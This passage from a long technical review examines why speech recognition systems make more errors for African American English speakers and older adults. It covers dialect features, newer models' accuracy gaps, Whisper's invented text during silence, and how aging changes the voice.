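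The labels for reduced clusters are another weak point. Two people coded 2,714 of the words by ear and agreed on only 60%. The aligner agreed with one of them on 64% and with the other on 41%. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.18, 0.29 and 0.06 for these three comparisons. Many speakers weaken a final "t" without dropping it completely, so the choice between "reduced" and "full" is often arbitrary. Random labeling mistakes usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so cluster reduction may matter more than the table suggests.

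The estimated effect of the null copula could be too large. Utterances with and without the verb came from different mixes of places and decades, and the statistical models did not adjust for which part of CORAAL each utterance came from. They did give each speaker a separate baseline, which should remove some of the difference in recording quality. Utterances with a null copula may also be more casual and contain more of the other AAE features that the team did not label, such as double negation. Those features would then cause some of the extra errors.

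These results can be reconciled with the 2020 audit. The audit's linguist counted seven times as many pronunciation features as grammatical ones, so pronunciation could cause more errors overall even if grammatical features tend to have larger effects. Nobody has yet multiplied each feature's effect by its frequency in ordinary speech to find which features cause the most errors.

### Whether "They're almost alike" is an error

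One of the study's examples comes from a girl in Washington, recorded in the late 1960s, who was talking about the game Simon Says. She said "They almost alike" and paused. The utterance lasts one second and contains both a null copula and a word, "almost", that ends in a reducible cluster. CORAAL's transcript has the three words as she said them. Here is how some possible transcripts would score:

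| Transcript | Difference from the reference | WER |
|---|---|---|
| they almost alike | none | 0% |
| they're almost alike | "they're" for "they" | 33% |
| they are almost alike | "are" inserted | 33% |
| they almos alike | "almos" for "almost" | 33% |
| they almost like | "like" for "alike" | 33% |

Only the last of these loses her meaning. "They're almost alike" expresses her meaning in mainstream grammar, and "they almos alike" may be the closest to how she sounded. Word error rate penalizes all four equally.

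Corrections of this kind could account for much of the null copula effect. In an eight-word utterance, one added verb raises the WER by 12.5 points, which is within the range that Mojarad and Tang found. But they did not examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. The results for wav2vec 2.0 also give some reason for doubt, because its null copula effect was about as large as Kaldi's even though it had no separate language model to supply a verb. Either it had learned common word sequences from its training transcripts, for which Mojarad and Tang cite some evidence, or much of the effect comes from ordinary misrecognition.

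Recognizers can also correct grammar without a separate language model. In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) took four models that had already learned from speech without transcripts and trained them as recognizers on 100 hours of audiobooks. The recognizers added an "-s" ending 1,268 times to CORAAL speech, compared with 711 times in a somewhat smaller set of recordings of white speakers. AAE speakers can leave off this ending, as in "she call your name". The recognizers also spelled some words as they were pronounced, such as "dat" for "that" and "an" for "and". Both count as errors because CORAAL's transcribers kept AAE grammar but used standard spelling for AAE pronunciations.

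Whether a verb added by the software counts as an error should depend on what the transcript is for. An added "are" does not affect someone who asks a phone to compare two products, and someone dictating a letter to a bank may want it. An added present-tense verb does not change the meaning, because AAE speakers do not drop "was" or "were". But a linguist studying the null copula would lose the evidence they need, and a journalist would quote words that the person did not say.

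Speakers also have an interest in exact transcripts, because software that changes AAE grammar without notice treats it as wrong, much as many schools have. These changes are also hard to catch. People increasingly use automatic transcripts as first drafts, and a person checking one will probably notice "they almost like" but has no reason to question "they're almost alike". A visible setting that lets users choose between exact and edited text would address most of these objections.

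Comparisons between groups of speakers should count corrections separately. Mojarad and Tang propose reference transcripts that accept more than one form of a word with a reduced cluster, so that "tes" for "test" would not count as a recognition failure. Transcripts could also accept both "they" and "they're", and studies could report the number of added verbs alongside the WER. Otherwise, a gap between AAE speakers and others combines changes that most users would accept with errors that make a transcript useless.

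This tolerance should not extend to habitual "be". The transcript "I'll be in my office by 7:30" is grammatical in mainstream English, but it changes both the speaker's words and their meaning.

### Habitual "be" and the words around it

Martin and Tang collected every "be" in the more than 100 hours of CORAAL interviews then available. After removing those from non-Black interviewers, they had 376 habitual uses and 2,974 others. They tested Google's commercial system and Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech, both on the utterance alone and on the speaker's whole turn. They counted a transcript of habitual "be" as correct only if it kept the habitual meaning.

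| System and audio | Habitual "be" correct | Other "be" correct |
|---|---|---|
| Google, utterance | 33% | 72% |
| Google, whole turn | 29% | 77% |
| DeepSpeech, utterance | 8% | 39% |
| DeepSpeech, whole turn | 15% | 49% |

Habitual and ordinary "be" sound alike, so pronunciation of the word itself is unlikely to explain such large differences in accuracy. The differences remained after Martin and Tang adjusted for background noise, speaking speed and errors in the rest of the passage. With more context, Google's system became more accurate on ordinary "be" but slightly less accurate on habitual "be". One would expect this if the system drew on sentence patterns that do not include the habitual form, though the four-point drop amounts to only about 16 examples.

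Words near habitual "be" also had more errors. In Google's transcripts of single utterances, the WER was 55% for the words before habitual "be" and 48% for the words after it, compared with 37% and 35% around other uses of "be". Martin and Tang suggest a "domino effect", in which one wrong word makes others more likely because a language model scores each word partly by its neighbors. If a system outputs "cooking" for "melting" in "melting ice", then "rice" fits better than "ice".

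The evidence that errors spread from "be" to nearby words is suggestive. When a system got "be" wrong, it also made more errors on the words on either side, whether or not the "be" was habitual. But a mumbled passage would produce the same pattern, and the adjustments for noise and speed only partly account for mumbling. After controlling for the accuracy of "be", the extra errors near habitual "be" shrank and were no longer significant in several of the comparisons. Martin and Tang also conclude that earlier words had more effect than later ones, probably because some language models use only the preceding text. DeepSpeech's results fit that conclusion, but in Google's, errors after "be" mattered slightly more.

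Both systems date from 2020 or earlier, but the 2026 study also supports treating grammar as a separate source of error. It found a large null copula effect in systems of three different designs. These experiments do not show how often a current LLM-based system turns "I be" into "I'll be".

### Vowels and other sounds

Pronunciation differences other than dropped consonants also cause errors. In *Uneven success*, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) used a transcription tool built on Microsoft's speech service to transcribe conversation and reading by African American, white, Mexican American and Native American speakers from the Pacific Northwest. They coded the recordings for 18 pronunciation features that vary between social groups, and these accounted for 20% of the errors. This is a share of all errors, including those for white speakers, so it does not measure how much of the gap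 between groups is due to dialect.

Wassink (2021) gave preliminary results for 16 people in a talk on *Uneven success* before it was published. The number of errors per 100 words was 1.6 for white speakers, 3.6 for African American speakers, 6.3 for Yakama speakers and 6.6 for Mexican American speakers. Examples included "pen" transcribed as "pin" and "dawn" as "done". Mojarad and Tang describe cluster reduction as the most frequent source of AAE-related errors in the published article. In the talk's figures, it caused only about 1% of all errors for the African American speakers, but there were only three such speakers, too few to rank individual features.

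A later word-list study by Scott and colleagues, from the same university, examined eleven features. The errors for African American speakers were most closely tied to two vowel patterns. One was keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" apart, which many people in the western United States do not do, and the other was merging the vowels of "pin" and "pen". The team checked 200 of the errors against the audio and found the expected pronunciation in about 85% of those they had attributed to a dialect feature, though the feature may not have caused the error. The method also makes vowels look more important than they would be in conversation, because the phrase "write ___ today" gives a system no context for choosing between "pen" and "pin".

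Similar failures affect other dialects. Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found more vowel errors for people from eastern Tennessee than for people from central Pennsylvania reading the same texts. They attributed 50.2% of the errors in the Tennessee recordings to the Southern Vowel Shift, a regional change in how people pronounce vowels.

Context can help a system avoid some of the errors that pronunciation causes. Mojarad and Tang (2025) ran 34 hours of Washington interviews through the large version of wav2vec 2.0, with and without an added language model. They looked at words that speakers can shorten by reducing a consonant cluster or saying "-in'" for "-ing". With the language model, the system got 8,283 of these words wrong, down from 12,734. Errors in which it wrote a word one sound away from what the speaker had said fell from 1,006 to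 277. This is a best case, because the language model was trained on transcripts of the same interviews. Even so, shortened pronunciations were associated with a WER about three points higher.

Those counts also suggest that resemblance to other words is not the main reason shortened words are misrecognized. Without the language model, only 8% of the errors were words that differed from the correct word by one sound. Most of the rest must have other causes, such as poor audio, unfamiliar speech patterns or nearby errors.

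### What speech models encode about a dropped consonant

If a speaker says "tes'" and the transcript has "guess", the system may have missed traces of the "t", or detected them but not used them. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, looked for such traces inside two models. Both models process sound in 12 successive layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. In a probing study, researchers train a small classifier on the numbers from a single layer. If the classifier can predict a feature of the speech, such as whether a consonant is missing, that layer contains information about the feature.

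The team took 6,760 words from interviews in Washington and Detroit, about half of them with reduced consonant clusters, such as "tes'" for "test". They trained and tested the classifiers on different speakers. The classifiers distinguished reduced from full clusters with about 70% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In wav2vec 2.0, accuracy peaked at layer 5 and rose again around layer 9. In Whisper, it climbed through the early layers, then leveled off. The sound before the missing consonant was enough for good accuracy, which suggests that speakers pronounce the "s" in "tes'" a little differently from the "s" in "test".

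In a further test, Mojarad and Tang used only words ending in "nt" or "nd". They trained classifiers on the "n" of reduced words, where the last consonant was missing, and then used them to sort fully pronounced words by ending. Accuracy peaked at 93% to 96%, around layer 9 in both models. The researchers conclude that the models represent a reduced cluster as a variant of the full one and preserve traces of the missing consonant.

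The high accuracy may also reflect word recognition. By layer 9, a model has combined information from the whole utterance, including the vowel and the neighboring words, so the classifier could succeed by recognizing "went" or "hand" without any trace of the final "t" or "d". The team limited how often any one word appeared but did not report using different words for training and testing. The labels also came from the same kind of forced alignment that agreed poorly with human listeners, which may partly explain why the classifiers could not separate reduced from full clusters more accurately.

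Under either explanation, the encoders hold enough information to identify many words with reduced clusters, so the errors may arise partly at the later step that turns this information into text. The probing study does not show whether they do, because it did not compare the classifiers' results with the transcripts. If so, developers might gain more from training that step on AAE speech than from building a more sensitive encoder.

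### Dialect density

Because features occur together, researchers often measure their combined frequency, which the 2020 audit called dialect density. Chang and colleagues ran their four recognizers on the 150 clips that the audit's linguist had coded. The correlation between dialect density and WER was between 0.44 and 0.61, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They report a correlation of 0.74 for the commercial systems in the audit. The slope of the line fitted to the clips was between about 0.8 and 1.1, so a clip with one more AAE feature per ten words had, on average, about one more error per ten words.

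The new correlations do not mean each feature causes one error. A third of the clips come from the Princeville cassettes, so these correlations have the same problem as those in the audit. People also use more dialect features when they speak casually, and casual speech is harder to transcribe in any variety.

The measure also gives every feature the same weight, so a dropped "t" counts as much as a missing "are". In Mojarad and Tang's study, however, the smallest effect of a null copula was three times the largest effect of consonant cluster reduction. Two clips with equal density can therefore differ considerably in how hard they are to transcribe. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by comparing passages with many and few features from the same interview, which would keep the speaker, room and microphone the same, and by counting grammar and pronunciation features separately.

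## Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Speech recognition has improved greatly since the 2020 audit, including for Black speakers. But in a 2026 test of nine models, every model made more errors for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often treat such gaps as temporary faults that larger models and more data will fix. Some newer designs also have a different problem: they can invent whole sentences when nobody is speaking.

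### Pretraining on speech without transcripts

Researchers initially hoped that models such as wav2vec 2.0 would close the gap, because they learn mostly from recordings without transcripts, which are much easier to collect. This approach has worked well for languages with little transcribed speech. Chang and colleagues cite a Māori recognizer that reached a WER of 23% with only four hours of recordings.

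To find out whether AAE speakers would benefit in the same way, the study compared its four pretrained recognizers with a fifth of the same design without pretraining. The test used 922 clips from CORAAL and 922 from interviews with young white Americans. The recognizer without pretraining had a WER of 75% for the CORAAL speakers and 65% for the white speakers. The four pretrained recognizers averaged 44% and 32%. Pretraining greatly reduced errors for both groups, but the gap between them grew from 9.5 to 12.5 percentage points.

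Among the pretrained models, WavLM had the smallest gap, with error rates of 28% for African American English speakers and 21% for white speakers. Its pretraining included English podcasts and YouTube videos, which suggests that the variety of the audio matters as well as the amount, though WavLM differs from the other models in more than its data. The white speakers were recorded in a soundproofed booth, so sound quality probably accounts for part of every gap in the study.

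Larger models do not necessarily perform more equally across groups either. Van Zee and Søgaard (2024) tested the Whisper family and Meta's MMS models on recordings in several languages and found bigger gaps between the best- and worst-served groups in the larger models. Their groups did not include AAE speakers, so the result is only a reason not to assume that a larger model will narrow the gap for them.

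### Nine models on the same test set

Ginjala and colleagues chose nine models that anyone can download, based on their popularity and their standing on the Open ASR Leaderboard in February 2026. One has no language model, three are versions of Whisper, and five have an LLM as the decoder. The team ran each on the voice commands in Fair-Speech:

| Model | Decoder | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Difference (points) |
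|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | none | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 |
| Whisper small | Whisper's own | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 |
| Whisper medium | Whisper's own | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Whisper's own | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | LLM | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | LLM | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | LLM | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 |
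| Granite-Speech 8B | LLM | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 |

The larger Qwen3-ASR was the most accurate model for both Black and white speakers. On Black speakers' commands, it made about a fifth as many errors as wav2vec 2.0, but it still made three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. A low overall error rate can therefore hide a large relative gap. The 2020 audit found a ratio of about two, but it used long interviews rather than short commands, so the higher ratio here does not show that the gap has grown.

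Whisper large-v3 looks like the exception. The 95% confidence intervals for its error rates overlap, at 9.6% to 10.8% for Black speakers and 8.2% to 10.6% for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that making Whisper larger narrows the gap. The error rate for Black speakers fell by almost half from the small version to the large one.

But the near-equality doesn't show that the system is fair, because it also depends on an unusually poor result for white speakers. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.3% for Asian speakers and 5.6% for Hispanic speakers, and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 2.8% for the same white speakers. The interval for white speakers is about five times as wide for Whisper large-v3 as for that Qwen model, which suggests that a small share of very badly transcribed recordings raises the average. Less than a tenth of these errors are inserted words, and the rest are missing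 or wrong words.

The intervals for all nine models are also too narrow. Ginjala and colleagues calculated them by resampling recordings as if each came from a different person, but the people in Fair-Speech recorded about 45 commands each. A few speakers who are hard to recognize can therefore affect a group's average more than the intervals reflect, which makes the smaller differences less certain. Gaps as large as Qwen3-ASR's are unlikely to disappear, especially since Herron and colleagues found higher error rates for Black speakers in the same dataset after averaging by speaker and matching people on their other traits.

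### Whether language models widened the gap

Ginjala and colleagues tested whether an LLM decoder would "correct" speech toward mainstream English, and concluded that it does not increase racial bias. They divided the highest error rate among seven ethnic groups by the lowest. This ratio ranged from 3.1 to 4.0 for the Whisper models and from 2.3 to 3.7 for the LLM-based ones.

That conclusion is too strong. Asian speakers often have the lowest error rate, so for many of the models the ratio does not compare Black speakers with white speakers. All five LLM-based models had a wider gap between Black and white speakers than the two larger Whisper models did, in both absolute and relative terms. Granite-Speech 8B, which scored best on the team's measure, also had a higher WER for Black speakers than Whisper large-v3 did.

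The error rate was lower with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B than with Whisper large-v3, by almost two points for Black speakers and more than six for white speakers. The other four LLM-based models did somewhat worse than Whisper large-v3 for Black speakers. The language models did not necessarily cause the wider gap. All of these systems were trained on different recordings and their encoders also differ, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the decoder.

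The two Granite models offer a cleaner comparison because they share an encoder and differ mainly in the size of the LLM. With the larger LLM, WER fell for both groups, by 1.3 points for Black speakers and 2.4 points for white speakers. Given the margins of error, the difference between these two changes may be due to chance.

The most likely reason is that short voice commands give speakers few chances to use AAE grammar, so the language model had little to "correct". Fair-Speech therefore mostly tests how well systems handle pronunciation, rather than the grammar that the fear about LLMs mostly concerns. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to spontaneous speech. To test the fear properly, researchers would have to run LLM-based models on conversations such as those in CORAAL.

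Ginjala and colleagues argue that the encoder matters more than the size of the LLM, especially how strongly the system compresses the audio before the LLM receives it. On Common Voice, the ratio between the worst and best accent groups was 1.8 for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, which compresses the audio least, 2.0 for Canary-Qwen, and 3.3 for Granite-Speech 2B, which compresses it most. But the pattern did not hold for ethnicity, the comparison that matters most for Black speakers, where Granite had a lower ratio than Qwen. Three models with different training data are also weak evidence for a general rule.

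### Sixteen systems released over four years

Metzger and colleagues looked for a trend over time by testing 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Google's Chirp 3 and Meta's Omnilingual ASR. None of their eight datasets covers AAE. Seven contain speakers of English as a second language, with first languages such as Vietnamese, Korean and Cantonese, and one contains regional accents from Britain and Ireland. The results therefore help show whether progress extends to neglected accents in general, but they are only indirect evidence about Black Americans.

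For each dataset, the team took the accent with the highest average WER and subtracted the WER for mainstream American English or, in the British and Irish data, standard southern English. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The team also calculated the correlation between a system's release date and its gap, which would be −1 if every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. It was −0.75 for the British and Irish recordings and −0.60 for one set of second-language speakers. The other six datasets showed no statistically significant decline.

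Neither decline closed the gap. On the British and Irish recordings, the gap widened again with the last few releases, and Omnilingual ASR's gap equaled the four-year average of 9.2 points. In the second-language set, the system that did best for Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

However, the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that nothing improved. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline. The eight datasets also come from only four collections, and for one of them the mainstream comparison is a single recording that one of the researchers made.

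Metzger and colleagues also averaged the increases in WER across all cases where a later system did worse than an earlier one. The average increase was larger for the neglected accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in six. On one set of short sentences, the average increase was 14.1 points for native speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for mainstream American speakers. In the worst case, WER for the Nkore speakers rose by 65 points from a 2022 version of Whisper to Meta's 2023 MMS. In another case, a 2022 Whisper correctly transcribed "the salt shaker is empty", but NVIDIA's 2025 Canary-Qwen produced "the sword sheikah is empty".

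The choice of systems partly explains this pattern. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and its developers reported that Whisper did better on some standard English tests. A customer who wanted English transcripts could have stayed with Whisper. But a customer who upgrades to a new model because of its score on mainstream English cannot be sure that it will do as well for other accents. AAE speakers face the same risk if developers do not check for it.

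### Why a decoder invents text

Falling error rates can also conceal a change in the kind of error. A model such as wav2vec 2.0 usually turns unclear sound into misspelled or garbled words, while Whisper can hallucinate a fluent sentence. Its decoder estimates each piece of text from the audio and the text so far. When the audio is silent or missing, it provides almost no information about the next word, and the estimate becomes close to

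P(next piece of text | text so far)

This is a language model continuing its own text. It usually produces something common in the training data, such as the closing words of a video. If the decoder repeats a phrase, the repetition becomes part of the text it is continuing, which makes another repetition more likely and can lead to a loop. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes both kinds of error and proposes a list of the most common invented phrases that software can use to find and delete them.

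As a safeguard, Whisper's decoder estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and by default the software discards the text if that probability is above 60%. But this estimate comes from the same decoder that tends to produce text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports tests of three sizes of Whisper on recordings of everyday sounds without speech. With this safeguard on, the small, medium and large-v3 versions still produced text for 24%, 27% and 44% of the clips in one collection, and for 12%, 15% and 76% of the clips in a collection of street sounds. Large-v3 produced text most often in both collections, although it is the most accurate of the three on speech.

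Their remedy changes the decoder's internal numbers while it runs. They compared these numbers for clips that led to invented text with those for clips that Whisper correctly left blank, and found a few directions, B, along which the two differ most. The software then removes that part of the decoder's state h:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here α sets how much to remove. Applying this only when Whisper's output already suggests that there is no speech reduced large-v3's rate on the first collection from 44% to 8%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) made a similar change in the encoder and cut the rate on their own test recordings from 87% to 27%.

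However, software that more readily classifies audio as silence will sometimes discard real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method rejected between 0.4% and 10% of audiobook recordings as silence, depending on the model and test set. Audiobook readers speak clearly and steadily. People with faint voices or long pauses, whom the team did not test, could lose more of what they say.

### Silence and lost audio

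Ginjala and colleagues tested the nine models on poor audio by damaging the recordings in four ways: adding background noise, adding echo, inserting silence at a random point, or blanking out up to 30% of the audio in several places, much as a bad phone connection might. Noise and echo did little harm to the best models. With noise as loud as the speech, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's WER on Fair-Speech rose from 4.7% to 7.4%, and Whisper large-v3's rose from 7.8% to 12.1%.

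Blanking out 30% of the audio did far more damage, and the models reacted to it in different ways:

| Model | WER with 30% of audio missing | Inserted words | Share of insertions that were repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |

Qwen3-ASR inserted by far the fewest words that speakers had not said, although its LLM decoder's greater fluency might have been expected to produce more. The Granite models, which also use LLM decoders, inserted about 7,700 and 10,200 words, around half of them repetitions. An LLM decoder evidently neither causes repetition loops by itself nor prevents them.

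When much of the audio was missing, the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups fell for every model. It fell only because transcripts became bad for every group, so the smaller ratio is not an improvement.

Ginjala and colleagues also report that added silence can affect Whisper's accuracy much more for some accents than for others. When they added enough silence to make Common Voice recordings 25% longer, Whisper small's WER more than quadrupled for African accents but hardly changed for Canadian accents. With more silence, the effect mostly disappeared. In Whisper large-v3, adding a lot of silence lowered the WER for Indian accents but raised it from 8% to 30% for English accents.

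Such erratic results would be consistent with a few runaway transcripts dominating the averages. The African group has only 51 recordings. The Indian group has 511, but they contain only about 5,150 words, and a single looping transcript can add hundreds more. On undamaged audio, Whisper large-v3's WER for Indian accents was 19%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 44%. In one of those recordings, a sentence about a man named Boyd who was unpopular with officers became "the 1st day of the 1st day of", repeated over and over. These are real failures, and such a transcript is useless to the user, but the data can't show which accents are most at risk.

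The evidence on race comes from the undamaged Fair-Speech recordings. Whisper small inserted 3.4 words per 100 for Black speakers and 0.8 for white speakers. The figures were 1.3 and 0.6 for Whisper large-v3, and 1.1 and 0.7 for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B. Both Granite models inserted more words for white speakers. Not all of these words are hallucinations. The scoring software splits contractions, so if a speaker says "they" and the system writes "they're", the added "are" counts as an insertion. Some of the extra insertions for Black speakers may be corrections of AAE grammar.

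### Invented sentences in interviews with stroke survivors

The best-known study of hallucination in real speech, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is about people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. In spring 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, through OpenAI's Whisper service twice. The recordings came from interviews with 437 Americans with and without aphasia. Because invented text tended to differ between runs, the researchers looked for transcripts that had changed and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand.

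The team found invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. One person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The transcript from the first run added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the one from the second run added an egg wash. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the team judged harmful. The largest category was violence. For example, one transcript added a knife and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella. Others had made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", which the team linked to YouTube material in OpenAI's data. The true rate was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method misses any invented text that was the same in both runs.

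The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Among people of similar age, gender, race and education, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the difference partly to pauses. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

Pauses fit the mechanism, but they seem to explain only part of the difference. Among speakers with aphasia, recordings with invented text were 42% silent, compared with 41% for those without it. In the team's statistical model, the 26-point difference in silence between the two groups raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Aphasia itself raises them by another 44%, though that estimate could be due to chance. The model shows no clear effect of being African American, but with only 27 African American participants, it had little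 chance of detecting one.

OpenAI's service improved quickly. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, it invented text on only 12. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI invented none on the same recordings, so the researchers considered the problem specific to OpenAI at the time. That comparison favors the competitors, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed and did not look for others on which a competitor might fail. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which introduced a modified Whisper for word-for-word transcripts, reports no harmful inventions on the same recordings but repetitive loops on ten of them.

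These faults matter because Whisper is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes it as no longer the most accurate model but "still the one in production". Developers have also trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, and those models may have picked up the same faults.

### Commercial services

Transcription companies update their models often, but audits take years to appear. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services on interviews with people with and without aphasia. Every service did worse for speakers with aphasia. Rev AI, the most accurate, had a word error rate (WER) of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for those without. Microsoft, the least accurate, had rates of 17% and 9%. WER was also higher for African American speakers than for white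 speakers after the team adjusted for aphasia, pauses and background noise.

The study appeared in June 2026, but the team collected its transcripts in October 2023, and Google has since twice replaced the model they tested. The word-list study by Scott and colleagues, published in 2025, used transcripts from 2022. Metzger and colleagues tested a recent commercial model, Google's Chirp 3 from October 2025, but not on AAE. None of the three studies covers a commercial model released in 2026, so they don't show how well the versions now on sale transcribe Black speakers.

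## Error rates for older speakers

Results for older speakers vary more than results for Black speakers, partly because people of the same age differ widely in health and voice. Some people in their seventies get transcripts as accurate as anyone's, while transcripts for people with dementia can have more than twice as many errors as those for other older adults. Many comparisons by age also leave out nearly everyone over 65, the group most likely to show a difference.

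### How aging changes speech

Vipperla, Renals and Frankel (2010), in *Ageing Voices*, describe changes in every part of the body that produces speech. The lungs lose elasticity and the breathing muscles weaken, so older people move less air and often speak more quietly. In the larynx, cartilage stiffens and muscles waste, and the vocal folds vibrate less evenly. Phoneticians measure this unevenness as jitter (variation in timing from one vibration to the next) and shimmer (variation in loudness). Both are associated with a hoarse voice. The tongue loses strength, the jaw joint wears, and many people lose teeth, all of which can blur the differences between sounds.

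Studies conflict on how voice pitch changes with age. Some report that it falls by 40 to 60 hertz (vibrations per second) in both sexes after age 60. Others report that women's pitch falls after menopause, while men's falls until about age 60 and then rises.

Each of these changes could cause errors in a different way:

| Change | How it could mislead a system |
|---|---|
| Quieter voice | Speech stands out less from background noise |
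| Different pitch | Vowels match the training recordings less closely |
| Jitter and shimmer | The sound varies within a single vowel |
| Slower speech, longer pauses | The software may cut the speaker off, or invent text during the silence |
| Weaker tongue and jaw movement | Similar vowels and consonants become harder to tell apart |

Voices age at different rates, depending on health, smoking, occupation and way of life. Illness also becomes more common with age, so researchers comparing age groups can mistake the effects of disease for those of aging. Herron and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary test set in which 1 in 20 men has Parkinson's disease, compared with 1 in 100 women. The men would have a higher error rate because more of them have the disease, but the difference could be mistaken for an effect of sex.

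Dentures can alter sounds made against the teeth, such as "s", and people with hearing loss may find it harder to monitor their own speech. Vipperla and colleagues list tooth loss among the changes of old age but did not test its effect on recognition, and they did not examine dentures or hearing.

### Which changes cause errors

To find out which changes matter, Vipperla and colleagues used recordings of arguments before the US Supreme Court, which suit comparison because the recording setup stayed the same for years and everyone speaks in a similar formal style. They compared 27 speakers aged 30 to 45 with 12 healthy speakers aged 60 to 85. The system they used had separate acoustic and language models, and the acoustic model was trained on 90 hours of speech from the court. WER was 30.4% for the younger group and 40.4% for the older one. The older speakers' words were slightly easier for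 the language model to predict (perplexity of 170 against 178), so their choice of words is unlikely to explain the gap.

The team then took 400 utterances from eight younger speakers and altered one trait of the voice at a time. Older men in the recordings had a pitch about 10% lower than younger men, so the team lowered the pitch by 10%. WER rose only from 32.1% to 33.2%. Adding enough jitter to make the voices sound very hoarse raised it to 32.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. To add shimmer, they multiplied the sound x in each vibration by a slightly different amount:

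x′ = x · (1 + r·α)

Here r is a random number between −0.5 and 0.5, and α was at most 0.10, so loudness changed by up to 5%. WER stayed at 32.1%. Pitch and hoarseness together therefore seem to account for about one point of the ten-point gap.

Differences in how people form sounds are a more likely cause. When the team tested how often the system identified individual speech sounds correctly, some suffered far more than others:

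| Sound | Younger men | Older men |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel in "now" | 73.2% | 57.5% |
| Vowel in "father" | 67.5% | 52.8% |
| Vowel in "cat" | 53.2% | 41.5% |
| "h" | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| "t" | 41.3% | 37.1% |
| "n" | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| "s" | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| "b" | 67.5% | 68.0% |

The vowels with the largest drops require the speaker to lower the jaw a long way. Several of the affected consonants, such as "t", "l" and "r", depend on precise movements of the tongue tip. Nearly all of the older men's speech sounds also fitted the acoustic model less well than the younger men's, even those the system still identified correctly. The training speakers whose ages the team knew averaged 44, so part of the problem may be that the system was trained on too few older voices.

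The experiment is weaker evidence about current systems. The 2010 system reduced sound to features designed to leave out much of the vocal folds' effect, so its tolerance of hoarse voices may not carry over to other designs. Newer models were also trained on thousands of times as much audio.

### The same speakers over the years

Showing whether a person's transcripts get worse with age requires recordings of that person at different ages. Vipperla, Renals and Frankel, in *Longitudinal study of ASR performance on ageing Voices* (2008), followed seven healthy Supreme Court justices from 1999 on, using about 200 utterances per justice for each year. The youngest was 59 at the start, and the oldest was 87 at the end.

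Error rates fluctuated from year to year but trended upward for all seven justices. If age made no difference, each trend would be as likely to fall as to rise, and the chance of all seven rising would be 1 in 128. Three of the individual trends were also statistically significant. One woman's word error rate rose from 61.5% at 66 to 73.9% at 74. The oldest justice's rate stayed between 46% and 52% from 79 to 86, then reached 55% at 87. The researchers found no age at which errors suddenly increased for everyone.

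The justices' average WER was 47.8%, compared with 36.4% for lawyers whom the team assumed to be between 25 and 55. That gap could have causes other than age, because the team trained the acoustic model entirely on lawyers, and justices mostly ask questions while lawyers answer them. The trends avoid this problem because they compare each justice with his or her own earlier speech. A gradual change in the subjects before the court could still look like aging, but it should affect all the justices, and the trends differed considerably in strength between justices.

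The team also tried adapting the system to each speaker. The acoustic model stores an average sound pattern μ for each unit of speech, and the adaptation shifts all these averages to fit one person:

μ′ = Aμ + b

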